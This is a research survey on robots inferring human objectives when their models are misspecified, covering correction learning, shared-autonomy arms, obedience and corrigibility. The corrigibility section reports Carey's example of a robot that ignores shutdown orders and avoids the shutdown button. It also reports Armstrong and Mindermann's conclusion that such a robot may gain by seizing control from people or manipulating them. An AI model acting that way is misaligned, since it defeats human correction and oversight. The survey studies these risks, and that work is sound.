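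The system also fell short of 60 updates a second because replanning the path took too long, and the robot did not register further pushes until it had finished the update. Bobu and colleagues say that people typically felt the arm change course and then let go. The search for the smallest push could fail if it began from a bad starting point. If it returned a push that was too large, the robot would underestimate how much of the person's effort was wasted and learn too much from the correction.

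### Ignoring a push that the person meant

When a robot discounts a push, it may be ignoring someone who pushed clumsily while trying to correct a feature the robot already represents. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can impair learning. The study compared three learning methods on a robot arm that carried a cup past a pitcher of water: the method of Bobu and colleagues, a method that updated one feature at a time, and the study's own method, also called StROL, which uses a neural network to adjust the older update rule. The network is trained beforehand on simulated pushes so that a wider range of imperfect pushes will move the weights towards the right values.

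Twelve people taught the arm three tasks, and the robot had all the features it needed. Regret was significantly lower with StROL than with either alternative, and people spent less time correcting the robot. With both alternatives, some people corrected the robot for a long time with little improvement, and others gave up after a few pushes. Mehta and colleagues note that a robot using Bobu and colleagues' method may learn nothing from someone whose corrections are very noisy.

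Since no features were missing, this study could show the harm of discounting pushes but not the benefit. StROL also had an advantage because its training included the objectives of two of the three tasks. When its training assumed the wrong objectives, in simulations of a robot arm, StROL did about as well as the alternatives. The user study did not include the plain older rule, so it does not show how much of the regret came from ignoring pushes.

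Wasted effort may also not be good evidence of a missing feature. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treat a correction as better than what the robot was about to do, but not necessarily as the best behaviour the person can imagine. On this view, a hurried correction could be inefficient even if the robot has all the relevant features. They learned from 876 corrections by 120 people and from the robot's behaviour just before people intervened. The corrections were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while the earlier behaviour, which β̂ does not use, helped to predict interventions.

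Other researchers have asked people for more information than a push contains. Ngui and colleagues keep the robot's movement fixed and let a person move objects in a virtual scene until the movement is acceptable, so the correction can only be about the objects the person moved. They tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models could learn this from corrections to the arm, but one model learned it when they moved the laptop. They made these corrections themselves and have not yet tested the idea with users.

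People can also say what they mean while they push. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the robot uses a language model to work out which of its features the words refer to and how their weights should change, then combines this with the push. In a driving simulator, 15 non-experts taught a car more accurately this way than with steering corrections alone (p = 0.040), and they preferred it (p = 0.022). Processing the speech took roughly three to six seconds per correction, far longer than the 17 milliseconds that Bobu and colleagues aimed for.

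The language model can only choose among the features the robot already has. Participants sometimes said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond directly to any feature, and the system then relied more on the steering correction. If a person's words refer to a missing feature, relying more on her push could bring back the unintended learning that β̂ was meant to prevent.

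## An assistive arm that shares control with its user

A robot arm mounted on a wheelchair can help a person with a disability open doors and pick things up. The user steers it with a joystick or a few keys, which is slow because the arm can move in more ways than the controls can express at once. In shared autonomy, the robot infers the user's goal and adds its own movement to theirs. If it infers the wrong goal, it pulls the arm away from where the user is steering, and they have to steer against it.

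*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) uses situational confidence to prevent this. The robot has a list of hypotheses, called intents, each with its own cost function. For reaching a place, the cost is the distance from that place, added up along the path. For a skill such as pouring, a neural network can compute the cost. If no intent on the list explains the person's steering, the robot gives her full control and can then learn the new intent from what she does.

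### Estimating β partway through a movement

The robot has to judge each intent before the person has finished moving. It does this by calculating the suboptimality of her path so far:

$$S_\theta = C_\theta(x_{0\to t}) + C_\theta(x^*_{t\to T}) - C_\theta(x^*_{0\to T})$$

The three terms are the cost of the path up to step t, the cost of the best way to finish from there, and the cost of the best complete path from the start. S is therefore the cost she has already wasted if θ is what she wants.

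Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of her first t steps is a sum over all the ways she could continue, divided by a sum over all complete paths. These sums are too large to compute for an arm with seven joints, so Zurek and colleagues approximate each one with a Gaussian around the best path. This gives

$$P(x_{0\to t}\mid\theta,\beta) \approx \left(\tfrac{\beta}{2\pi}\right)^{tk/2} H_\theta\; e^{-\beta S_\theta}$$

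where k is the number of values in each command (seven for this arm) and H depends on how sharply the cost curves around the best paths, but not on β. The sum over complete paths has tk more dimensions than the sum over continuations, and each extra dimension contributes a factor of √(β/2π). The logarithm of the likelihood is then (tk/2) log β − βS plus a constant. Its slope with respect to β is tk/(2β) − S, which is zero at

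$$\hat\beta_\theta = \frac{tk}{2S_\theta}$$

The estimate for physical corrections had the same form but used the effort wasted in a single push. Here the waste accumulates along the path, and the t in the numerator accounts for the person having more chances to make mistakes on a longer path.

If she steered perfectly, S would be zero and β̂ would be infinite after one step. Zurek and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant λ to S, which is equivalent to assuming beforehand that high values of β are less likely. With λ = 7 (an invented value), a perfect user would reach β̂ = 1 after two steps and β̂ = 5 after ten, so the robot would take over gradually.

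### The user's share of control

The robot picks the most probable intent and calculates the best next movement for it, u\*. It then blends this with the user's command a:

$$u = \alpha\, a + (1-\alpha)\,u^*, \qquad \alpha = \min(1,\, 1/\hat\beta)$$

The user's share of control, α, is 20% when β̂ is 5 and 50% when β̂ is 2. She has full control when β̂ is 1 or less.

Suppose the robot knows two goals, and after 10 steps the user's path has a suboptimality of 60 for the first goal and 70 for the second. If β is fixed at 1, and the priors and curvature terms are equal, the odds on the first goal are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. But the estimates of β for the two goals are only 70/120 = 0.58 and 70/140 = 0.5, so the user keeps full control. The robot would take 80% of the control only if the suboptimality for one goal were as low as 7.

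Estimating β does not make the robot's belief much more cautious in this example. If the robot computes each goal's likelihood with that goal's own β̂, the odds are (7/6)³⁵, still about 220 to 1. The user is protected because her share of control depends on β̂, not on the probability of the goal.

The rule compares β̂ with 1, so the units of cost matter here too. If the units made every cost much larger, β̂ might never exceed 1, and the robot would never help. A learned cost also needs a scale comparable with that of the other costs, or its β̂ will be too high or too low for the same quality of steering.

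### Belief and confidence in the same run

Zurek and colleagues compared the two measures while a simulated arm followed the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. The belief in one of the two known goals quickly rose to 1, because normalised beliefs measure only how well each goal fits relative to the other. The confidence in both goals stayed so low that the user would have had full control throughout.

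They also calculated how control would have been shared according to belief, using the formula

$$\alpha = \frac{P(\theta^*\mid x_{0\to t})\,|\Theta| - 1}{|\Theta| - 1}$$

where θ\* is the most probable intent and |Θ| is the number of known intents. With two intents, α goes from 0 at a belief of one half to 1 at complete certainty. The paper defines α as the user's share, so as printed, the formula gives her full control when the robot is certain and none when it has no idea. But the reported result is that her share fell to zero as the belief went to 1. The formula therefore seems to give the robot's share, and the user's share would be one minus that.

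Zurek and colleagues argue that any other rule based only on the belief would also have helped with the wrong goal. Their main comparison was a standard blending method that uses distance. It picks the most probable goal with β fixed at 1 and sets the user's share of control to min(1, d/D), where d is the distance to that goal and D is the distance beyond which the robot does not help. If D were 50 centimetres, a user who passed 10 centimetres from a known goal on her way somewhere else would have only 20% of the control at that point.

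### Three tasks on a simulated arm

The researchers tested the methods on three tasks. In the first, the user moved the arm to one of the two goals the robot knew. In the second, she moved it to a goal the robot did not know. In the third, she poured out a cup, and both the skill and the location were new to the robot. The pandemic prevented the team from using a real arm, so people steered a simulated one with eight keys, six for moving the hand and two for rotating it.

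With an expert at the keys, confidence in the correct goal rose steadily in the first task, and the robot gradually took more control. In the other two tasks, confidence stayed low for both known goals, so the expert kept full control. The standard method inferred that the nearer known goal was the target in both tasks because the right path passed close to it, so the expert had to steer against the robot.

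A user study then tested the method with eleven people. They saw a reference path before each task, and the study measured how far their path was from it, how many keys they pressed and how smoothly the arm moved. For the known goal, the new method required less effort (p < 0.0001) and produced less error (p = 0.0013) than steering without help. It was also no worse than the standard method, within small margins.

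On the two unknown tasks, the new method required less effort than the standard one (p = 0.0005) and produced less error (p = 0.005), even before the robot had learned anything. It did better because it didn't interfere, and its results were close to those for steering without help. The researchers could rule out that it required over about 0.035 more effort than unaided steering, on a scale where unaided steering is 1. They measured the difference in error less precisely, and in the pouring task could rule out only an increase of more than 4.5, on a measure where the highest average error was about 15.

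Smoothness was a misleading measure for pouring. The standard method appeared more efficient than the others, and Zurek and colleagues think this is because it forced people to the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring. The robot had most of the control, so the arm moved smoothly without doing the task.

### Adding the missing intent to the list

If β̂ is below a threshold for every known intent, the robot should ask the person to teach it. Bobu and colleagues proposed the same flag rule for demonstrations. The person then steers the arm through the new task a few times without its assistance, and the robot learns a cost function for the task, a neural network with parameters φ.

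Training uses two sets of paths: the person's demonstrations D\*, and paths D_φ that an optimiser finds to be nearly the best under the network's current cost. The gradient of the training loss L is approximately

$$\nabla_\phi L \approx \frac{1}{|D^*|}\sum_{x\in D^*}\nabla_\phi C_\phi(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_\phi|}\sum_{x\in D_\phi}\nabla_\phi C_\phi(x)$$

Descending this gradient lowers the cost the network assigns to the demonstrated paths and raises the cost of its current lowest-cost paths. The optimiser then searches for new lowest-cost paths, and the process repeats. When these paths resemble the demonstrations, the two terms cancel and training stops.

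The robot adds the new cost function to its list and treats it like any other intent. It calculates β̂ for it, compares it with the rest and helps if the fit is good. Computation grows in proportion to the number of intents, but the robot can plan for all of them in parallel.

In the user study, each participant gave five demonstrations of each unknown task and then did both tasks again. For the unknown goal, the robot's help reduced effort compared with unaided steering, but did not reduce error or improve efficiency. For pouring, which is more complicated, it also made the movement more efficient. The reductions in effort (p < 0.0001) and gains in efficiency (p = 0.0054) were statistically significant, though the tests' degrees of freedom suggest that they combined both tasks. Before the robot learned the unknown tasks, participants rated every method poorly on them. Afterwards they said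 that the robot understood what they wanted and that its help was useful.

Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since the retest came last and each person had already demonstrated the task five times. The study also scheduled the demonstrations, so it shows that five can be enough to learn a useful intent, but not how reliably the robot would ask for them at the right time.

### A clumsy user or a new goal

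Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates tolerate only some bad steering, so an extremely noisy user heading for a known goal may look like someone with a new one. With seven joints, a person who incurs 3.5 units of excess cost at every step has a β̂ of 1 after ten steps and the same value after a hundred. The robot never helps her, though someone who steers this badly probably needs help more than most. If it asked her for demonstrations, it might add a poor copy of an intent already on its list.

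A robot makes the opposite mistake when it too readily treats steering as noise. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a controller that predicts one goal while the user steers towards another. If the controller filters out her command as noise, the arm may move to a goal she never intended.

In *Learning to Share Autonomy from Repeated Human-Robot Interaction*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey present SARI, a system that assesses how familiar the user's behaviour is instead of how suboptimal it is. SARI has no list of goals. It learns to imitate what the user did in earlier sessions and trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish her past behaviour from artificially distorted copies of it. The more familiar the discriminator rates her current behaviour, the more control the robot takes. After each session, the robot adds the new data and retrains, so it has no separate phase for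 learning new tasks.

A discriminator can accept clumsy steering if the user steered just as clumsily before. But unusually noisy steering still makes the robot give up control in the analysis by Jonnavittula and colleagues, which assumes an idealised robot moving along a line. By their formula, if the spread of the user's commands rises from its past value of 0.2 to 2, the robot's expected share of control on a familiar goal falls from its maximum to about 20%.

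The same analysis shows that a new goal is hardest when it is fairly near an old one. If the spread is 1 in both the past and the present, the bound on the final error peaks at about 12 centimetres, when the two goals are 1.4 metres apart. For goals 5 metres apart, the bound is less than 2 millimetres, because the robot can easily detect that the user is doing something else.

In *SARI* (2022), a simulated user with varying amounts of noise either opened a drawer, a task the robot had seen five times, or reached for a cup, a task it had never seen. The robot reduced the user's effort on the drawer at every noise level tested. Reaching for the cup took no more effort than without help, and often took less because the two movements began similarly. These results are encouraging, but the noise was random at every moment and would largely average out. The errors of a person who always drifts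 to one side, for example, would not average out and could look more like a new goal.

Another test shows that a robot can easily be too cautious. The comparison method drew several actions from a learned policy and gave up control if they differed. On a task the robot had seen five times, this method was so sensitive to small deviations that it rarely helped.

### Finding goals with a camera

More recent systems are designed to put the right goal on the list before the user needs it. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) attached a camera to the arm's hand and treated every object it detected as a possible goal. In a study with 18 people, they compared this system with unaided steering and with a robot given a list of goals beforehand.

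One task was to grasp an object behind and between two others. The robot with the list had only the two front objects listed. People did significantly worse with its help than when steering unaided, and they rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 without help and 2.1 with the camera. Nobody preferred it. One person thought the robot was stuck in an infinite loop, because it kept switching between the two wrong objects. The researchers had designed the task to be easy without help and hard for this robot, so the size of the difference is not typical.

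The robot's measure of confidence in this study was not a normalised probability. For a user command a and a goal at distance d, it was

$$c = 0.3\,(a\cdot r) + 0.7\,e^{-d}$$

where r is the direction to the goal. The score could therefore be low for every goal at once, as β̂ can. But it depends mostly on distance. If distances are in metres, a user who steers at right angles to a known object 10 centimetres away still leaves the score at 0.63, out of a maximum of 1. A robot can have an absolute measure of confidence and still fail to notice a missing goal, if the measure gives too little weight to what the person is doing.

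The robot with the camera did nearly as well as one with a complete and correct list. In a third task, people put groceries on a shelf while the objects on the table kept changing, so the list went out of date. People were significantly faster with the camera-equipped robot than when steering without help, and the task took less effort, but this robot had no significant advantage over the one with the list. Three of the 18 people preferred steering without help in every task, even when the robot's information was perfect.

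### Goals proposed by a language model

A camera can detect a cup but cannot list everything a person might want to do with it. *Casper* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to infer the user's intent from a brief period of steering. Once the user confirms that intent, the robot carries out the whole skill. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) points out that the intent such models rank highest often switches back and forth, and that recognising a task does not mean the robot can perform it reliably.

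In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose new goals throughout the interaction. After the user opens an oven, for instance, the model might add "put food in the oven". The robot keeps a probability for each goal and updates it according to how well the user's steering matches the movement that goal would require. No probability may exceed 0.95, so the robot can switch quickly to another goal.

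To decide when the list is long enough, the robot asks the language model for many proposals and groups those with the same meaning. If n is the number of proposals so far and f₁ is the number of groups with only one proposal, the estimated coverage is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Coverage is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next proposal will be one already seen. The robot stops collecting proposals when coverage reaches 0.95. If 20 proposals fell into groups of 10, 6, 3 and 1, coverage would be 0.95, and the robot would keep the three larger groups. The remaining 5% is the estimated chance that the language model's next proposal will be new. Although it resembles the probability of a catch-all hypothesis, it does not estimate the chance that the user wants something not yet proposed, so a goal that the model never proposes does not lower coverage.

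The robot therefore also checks the steering directly. If the user's command points more than 90 degrees away from the movement required for every proposed goal, the robot gives her full control and reports to the language model that none of its goals fitted. This test is much weaker than checking for a low β̂. If five goals required movements in independent random directions, a user with a sixth goal would steer more than 90 degrees away from all five only about 3% of the time. More proposals make an accidental match even more likely. Fu and colleagues also limit the harm by having the robot help only if a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, and even then take just 10% of the control.

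Twelve people tried the system on a real arm. On tasks where the robot already had relevant skills, they succeeded more often and finished sooner with it than with *Casper* or a method that steers a pretrained robot policy. On unfamiliar tasks, the robot began with no skills, so people did everything themselves the first time. The robot used their steering to write and improve code for the task, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded. Success rates and completion times were similar to those for unaided steering, but people spent less time at the controls, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new system. As in the study by Zurek and colleagues, practice may have helped, since people repeated the unfamiliar tasks only with the new system.

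## A robot deciding whether to obey an order

A robot that shares control can give its user more or less of the steering, but a robot that takes orders must either do what the person said or do something else. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot that tries to work out what a person wants should override her orders, and what happens if its model of her is wrong.

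### Orders as evidence

In each round the robot has a new set of possible actions. The person orders one of them, and the robot then decides which action to take. An action a earns a reward of θ·φ(a), the weighted sum of its features φ(a). Both the person and the robot want the reward to be high, but only she knows θ. She gives orders according to the Boltzmann model, so she sometimes makes a mistake. (Milli and colleagues define β the other way round, so that a high value means a more random person. Here a high β still means a more exact one.)

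A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. The alternative is a robot that estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action under its estimate. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns on average:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\theta\cdot\phi(a_R) - \theta\cdot\phi(a_H)\big]$$

where a_H is the action she ordered and a_R is the action the robot took.

Suppose earlier orders have made the robot 95% sure that a person likes her cup on the left of her desk, and she now tells it to put the cup on the right. If she gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the probability that she prefers the left falls to 68%, and the robot still puts the cup on the left. If she gives the wrong order only 1% of the time, the probability falls to 16%, and the robot obeys.

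Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model and acts on the posterior average of θ does at least as well on average, in every round, as one that obeys blindly. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it receives more orders, it learns θ and eventually obeys only the optimal ones. It can gain more over the blindly obedient robot when the person makes many mistakes, but it also learns more slowly from her because her orders are noisier evidence.

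A robot can do better than a person's orders only by sometimes disobeying them. The proof that such disobedience helps the person assumes that the robot's model is right.

### Wrong features and a wrong β

Misjudging how random the person is does no harm if the robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes her orders most probable. The weights come out too large or too small to make up for the wrong β, but the best action stays the same. With the posterior average, a wrong β can change the best action, because the average also depends on a prior over θ, and β determines how far the orders can move the robot away from that prior. In the cup example, changing the assumed error rate from 10% to 1% changed what the robot did.

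Wrong features are a more serious problem. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features that mattered, and gave the robot too many features or too few. The robot with extra features was more obedient than one with the right features, and it still eventually reached the maximum advantage. When features were missing, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could earn less than one that always obeyed.

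A robot with too few features disobeys some orders because no weights on those features make the ordered action the single best choice. Suppose its only feature is distance from the laptop, and it can put the cup 10, 20 or 30 centimetres away. A positive weight makes 30 centimetres the best choice, and a negative weight makes 10 the best. No weight makes 20 the single best choice, so if the person orders 20 because she also cares about the edge of the desk, the robot will put the cup somewhere else.

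Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including extra features. This conflicts with Bobu and colleagues' worry that richer hypothesis spaces make a misfit harder to detect, but the two concern different dangers. Extra features make the robot more willing to obey, but they also make it easier for the robot to attribute an order to the wrong reason.

### Testing the model on single orders

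A robot that uses maximum likelihood can test its features by checking how often it would disobey the first order it receives. It will follow that order whenever some choice of feature weights would make the order best, so a robot that would often disobey a first order is probably missing features. The robot has to limit the size of the weights, because otherwise no finite estimate is the most likely.

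In the test that Milli and colleagues propose, the robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten rounds in their simulation. For each of these orders, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to obey. If the proportion of orders it would have obeyed falls noticeably below one, it stays obedient from then on. Otherwise it begins to act on its own estimate. The robot earned more with the test than without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

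The test can detect missing features only when the robot lacks many of them. In a simulation with ten actions and random features, nine features are enough to make every action the best under some weights. Ten random points in nine dimensions are all corners of the shape they span, just as three random points in a plane are the corners of a triangle. A robot that lacked only the tenth feature would therefore always pass, however important that feature was to the person.

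When the robot has many features, a person's clumsy orders do not make the test wrongly indicate a missing feature, because the robot can explain even her worst orders. With few features, clumsy orders can cause this error. If she cared only about the cup's distance from the laptop, a careless order to put it 20 centimetres away would count as evidence against the robot's model, even though the model was correct.

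### When an error removes the reason to defer

Orders to stop matter most for safety. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators when they try to correct it, despite any incentive to resist. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that is uncertain about the objective can have a reason to accept being switched off, because the instruction is evidence about what the person wants. They used a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a robot pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

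Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this reason to obey can disappear if the robot's model contains a mistake. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

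The disaster happens in 5% of cases, when the error is present and θ is 1. Even if the person always gives the best order, the average result is −1.05. A shutdown button doesn't help. If she tells the robot to shut down after it has started the risky action, it compares the 0 it would get for shutting down with the 2 or 54 it expects from continuing. The robot can learn about θ from her order, but under the faulty formula continuing scores higher for every value of θ.

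If the robot has a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to, the average rises to 0.9. The person first orders the safe action, and if the robot takes the risky one anyway, she shuts it down. But the rule fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the shutdown button does not work. The faulty robot will take that route because it expects that a person who sometimes makes mistakes might shut it down.

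Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working robot try to get itself shut down. A reward equal to what the robot expected from continuing works only if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off. If the robot would be slightly better off, for example because it could reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. Carey thinks such a design is feasible in this framework but does not provide one.

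Carey also objects to the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, and the robot passes the test because its predictions of her orders all appear correct. It may then take the bad action every time, which means it would never shut down if shutting down was the good action.

One reply is that Carey's robot is uncertain about θ but has no doubt about the formula, which is wrong. Suppose the faulty robot gave the correct formula just a 1% chance and assumed that the person orders a shutdown by mistake at most once in 200 times. After a shutdown order, it would expect to lose about 11 by continuing, so it would shut down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) interprets Carey's result similarly, as showing that a system may still be incorrigible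 if its designers misspecify its uncertainty about the reward.

Carey had anticipated this reply. To be safe in this way, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but no computer can reason over all possible worlds and objectives. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain errors. Carey and the defenders of the original theorem agree about what follows from a correct model but disagree about whether designers can come close enough to one. Carey's example can't settle this, because it shows that one well-chosen error can be disastrous but not how common such errors are. Milli and colleagues also recommend that, for now, robots err on the side of obedience.

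A robot can remain uncertain about a person's goal even when she is perfectly rational and the robot's list of possible goals is correct. Suppose one goal requires turning left, while turning left or right serves another equally well. If both goals start at 50%, seeing her turn left raises the probability of the first to at most 67%, however rational she is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such a ceiling exists whenever the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another. The robot's objective is underspecified in this case, so observing her in a different situation could help.

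### Preferences or irrationality

When a person's orders or movements fit no objective on the robot's list, an objective may be missing or the robot may have the wrong model of how people act. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their β cannot distinguish between these two causes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar danger for AI systems that modify themselves. A system that discards concepts such as consent because they seem useless for its current task could later treat corrections about them as noise. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility and does not report observing it in deployed systems.

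Random mistakes average out over many observations, but people can also make systematic ones. Someone who always leaves 10 centimetres between the cup and the edge of a shelf may want that gap, or may misjudge depth by 10 centimetres, and her movements would be the same in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They suppose that the robot already has perfect knowledge of a person's policy, which is a complete description of what she would do in every situation. They explain this policy with a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is her policy.

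Every reward function fits a person's behaviour, because some planner will always turn that reward function into what she actually does. If she pushes a cup down towards the table, she may want it low and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want it high and always do the opposite of what would achieve that. The robot already knows her whole policy, so watching her in more situations cannot help. Whatever the robot does, some reward function fits everything it has seen and gives it at least half the largest possible loss.

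A natural reply is that the robot should prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They describe three absurd pairs that always fit:

- a planner that ignores the reward and outputs her actual behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything
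- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else

In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for any of the absurd pairs needs only a few more lines than a program for the policy. These pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, and a preference for simplicity does not rule them out.

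A sensible explanation is probably much longer. For instance, it would have to include exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, so a person's behaviour does not determine which explanation others would accept. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

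Another part of the argument does not depend on the conjecture. Every explanation (p, R) has a reversed version in which both the reward and the planner's response to it have the opposite sign. The two signs cancel, so the reversed version predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

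The argument has a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that reasonable languages can express their few basic operations briefly, but they concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also argue that neither counting computing time nor requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex removes the problem.

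They use a poker game to illustrate what might help. Alice holds a strong hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to charm him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see Alice's calculation would know which reward she had, provided the observer understood what each part of the calculation stood for.

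Most people would judge Alice by how she behaves at other times, such as when she knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann think this works because people share assumptions about what others tend to want and how sensible they are. They call these normative assumptions and conclude that a robot needs some too, since it cannot learn them from behaviour alone.

They also conclude that a robot that aims to satisfy a person's true preferences will gain by taking control away from her if she is not fully rational. It may even gain by changing what she does, for instance through manipulation. This can happen even if the robot gives only a small probability to a reward function that would be very easy to satisfy once she had changed.

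### How small an error can matter

The Boltzmann model makes the strong normative assumption that people are more likely to take better actions, which excludes a person who always does the opposite of what she wants. This assumption lets a robot learn from behaviour. The practical issue is how far people can depart from the model before the robot learns the wrong thing.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a model of behaviour as a function from rewards to policies. The person behaves according to a function g and the robot assumes a function f. If her true reward is R\*, the robot sees the policy g(R\*) and, given enough data, learns some reward R_h for which

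$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The robot's model f is ε-robust to g if every R_h that satisfies this equation lies within a distance ε of R\*. The full definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the error stays within ε when the robot's model is correct.

Skalse and Abate compare two rewards by how they rank policies. They remove differences that do not affect the ranking, scale both rewards to the same length, and then measure the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that the person loses little if the robot pursues the learned reward instead of the true one.

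By this measure, a Boltzmann model with the wrong β does no harm, which agrees with what Milli and colleagues found for maximum likelihood. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already shown that the Boltzmann model tolerates more error than this if the robot only needs to know which behaviour is best. The model then works as long as the person takes the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error.

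Small errors matter much more in other parts of the model, such as the discount rate γ, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed γ differs at all from the person's own, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about the probable results of the person's actions.

For example, suppose a person can walk straight to her desk or go by way of the kitchen. The robot assumes that γ is 0.95, but for her it is 0.94. The table gives the rewards for each part of the journey under two hypotheses. (The numbers are invented, but the construction is the one Skalse and Abate use.)

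| Reward function | Straight to desk | To kitchen | Kitchen to desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 190 | −200 |

At γ = 0.95, the route through the kitchen is worth 0 under A and 190 − 0.95 × 200 = 0 under B. Both hypotheses therefore predict the same behaviour, and the robot cannot tell them apart however long it watches her walk to her desk. At γ = 0.94, the kitchen route is still worth 0 under A, but it is worth 190 − 188 = 2 under B, which is more than the straight route. If A is her true reward and the robot learns B, an error of 0.01 in γ reverses the order of the two routes, which is a distance of 1.

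If the robot kept planning with 0.95, it would still go straight to the desk under B. The error would appear only if the robot used what it had learned with a different γ. In other cases, the error appears even at the robot's own γ, and the theorem holds for any γ used to judge the result. Making the error in γ smaller does not help, because larger rewards can offset the reduction. In the earlier paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would give similar rankings, but they left the question for later work.

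They also prove that a model can fail even if it predicts behaviour almost perfectly. Someone who cares very slightly about a reward R behaves almost like someone who cares very slightly about its opposite, since both act nearly at random, so a tiny error in the predicted behaviour can make the robot learn the opposite of what the person wants. Requiring all rewards to have the same length does not always solve this, because most of that length can come from rewards that cancel out, like the 190 and −200 in the example.

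### The case for expecting smaller errors

These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to prevent a guarantee. Hypothesis B is implausible for someone walking to her desk. If the robot considered only rewards between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in γ could change the value of the kitchen route by at most 0.1, which is too little to affect the choice. The theorem about nearly perfect predictions assumes that the robot considers every possible reward of a certain length, so it does not apply to Bobu and colleagues' robot arm, which considers only weighted sums of three features.

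Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the hypothesis space may avoid some of their negative results. They note that if the true reward is probably simple and the robot looks for simple rewards, its model only needs to be robust for those. But the restricted space must still contain the true reward. A designer who uses a short list to protect the robot from a wrong model of people therefore increases the risk that an objective is missing.

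Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that a small bias in someone's behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary designs the bias. But they identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be.

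Skalse and Abate dispute how much this shows. They point out that Hong and colleagues measure error by the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, and by that measure a very small reward is close to its own opposite. The analysis also requires that a single reward fits the data best, which is often untrue, and many of the results rely on a mathematical condition that Hong and colleagues do not check for realism. These objections limit where the guarantee applies, but they do not show that large errors are common. Neither a guarantee under special conditions nor a worst case shows how often a robot working with real people would go badly wrong.

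Designers can also include more human psychology in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues in which a computer infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This can correct for the biases the designer lists, but an unlisted bias causes the same problem as an unlisted objective.

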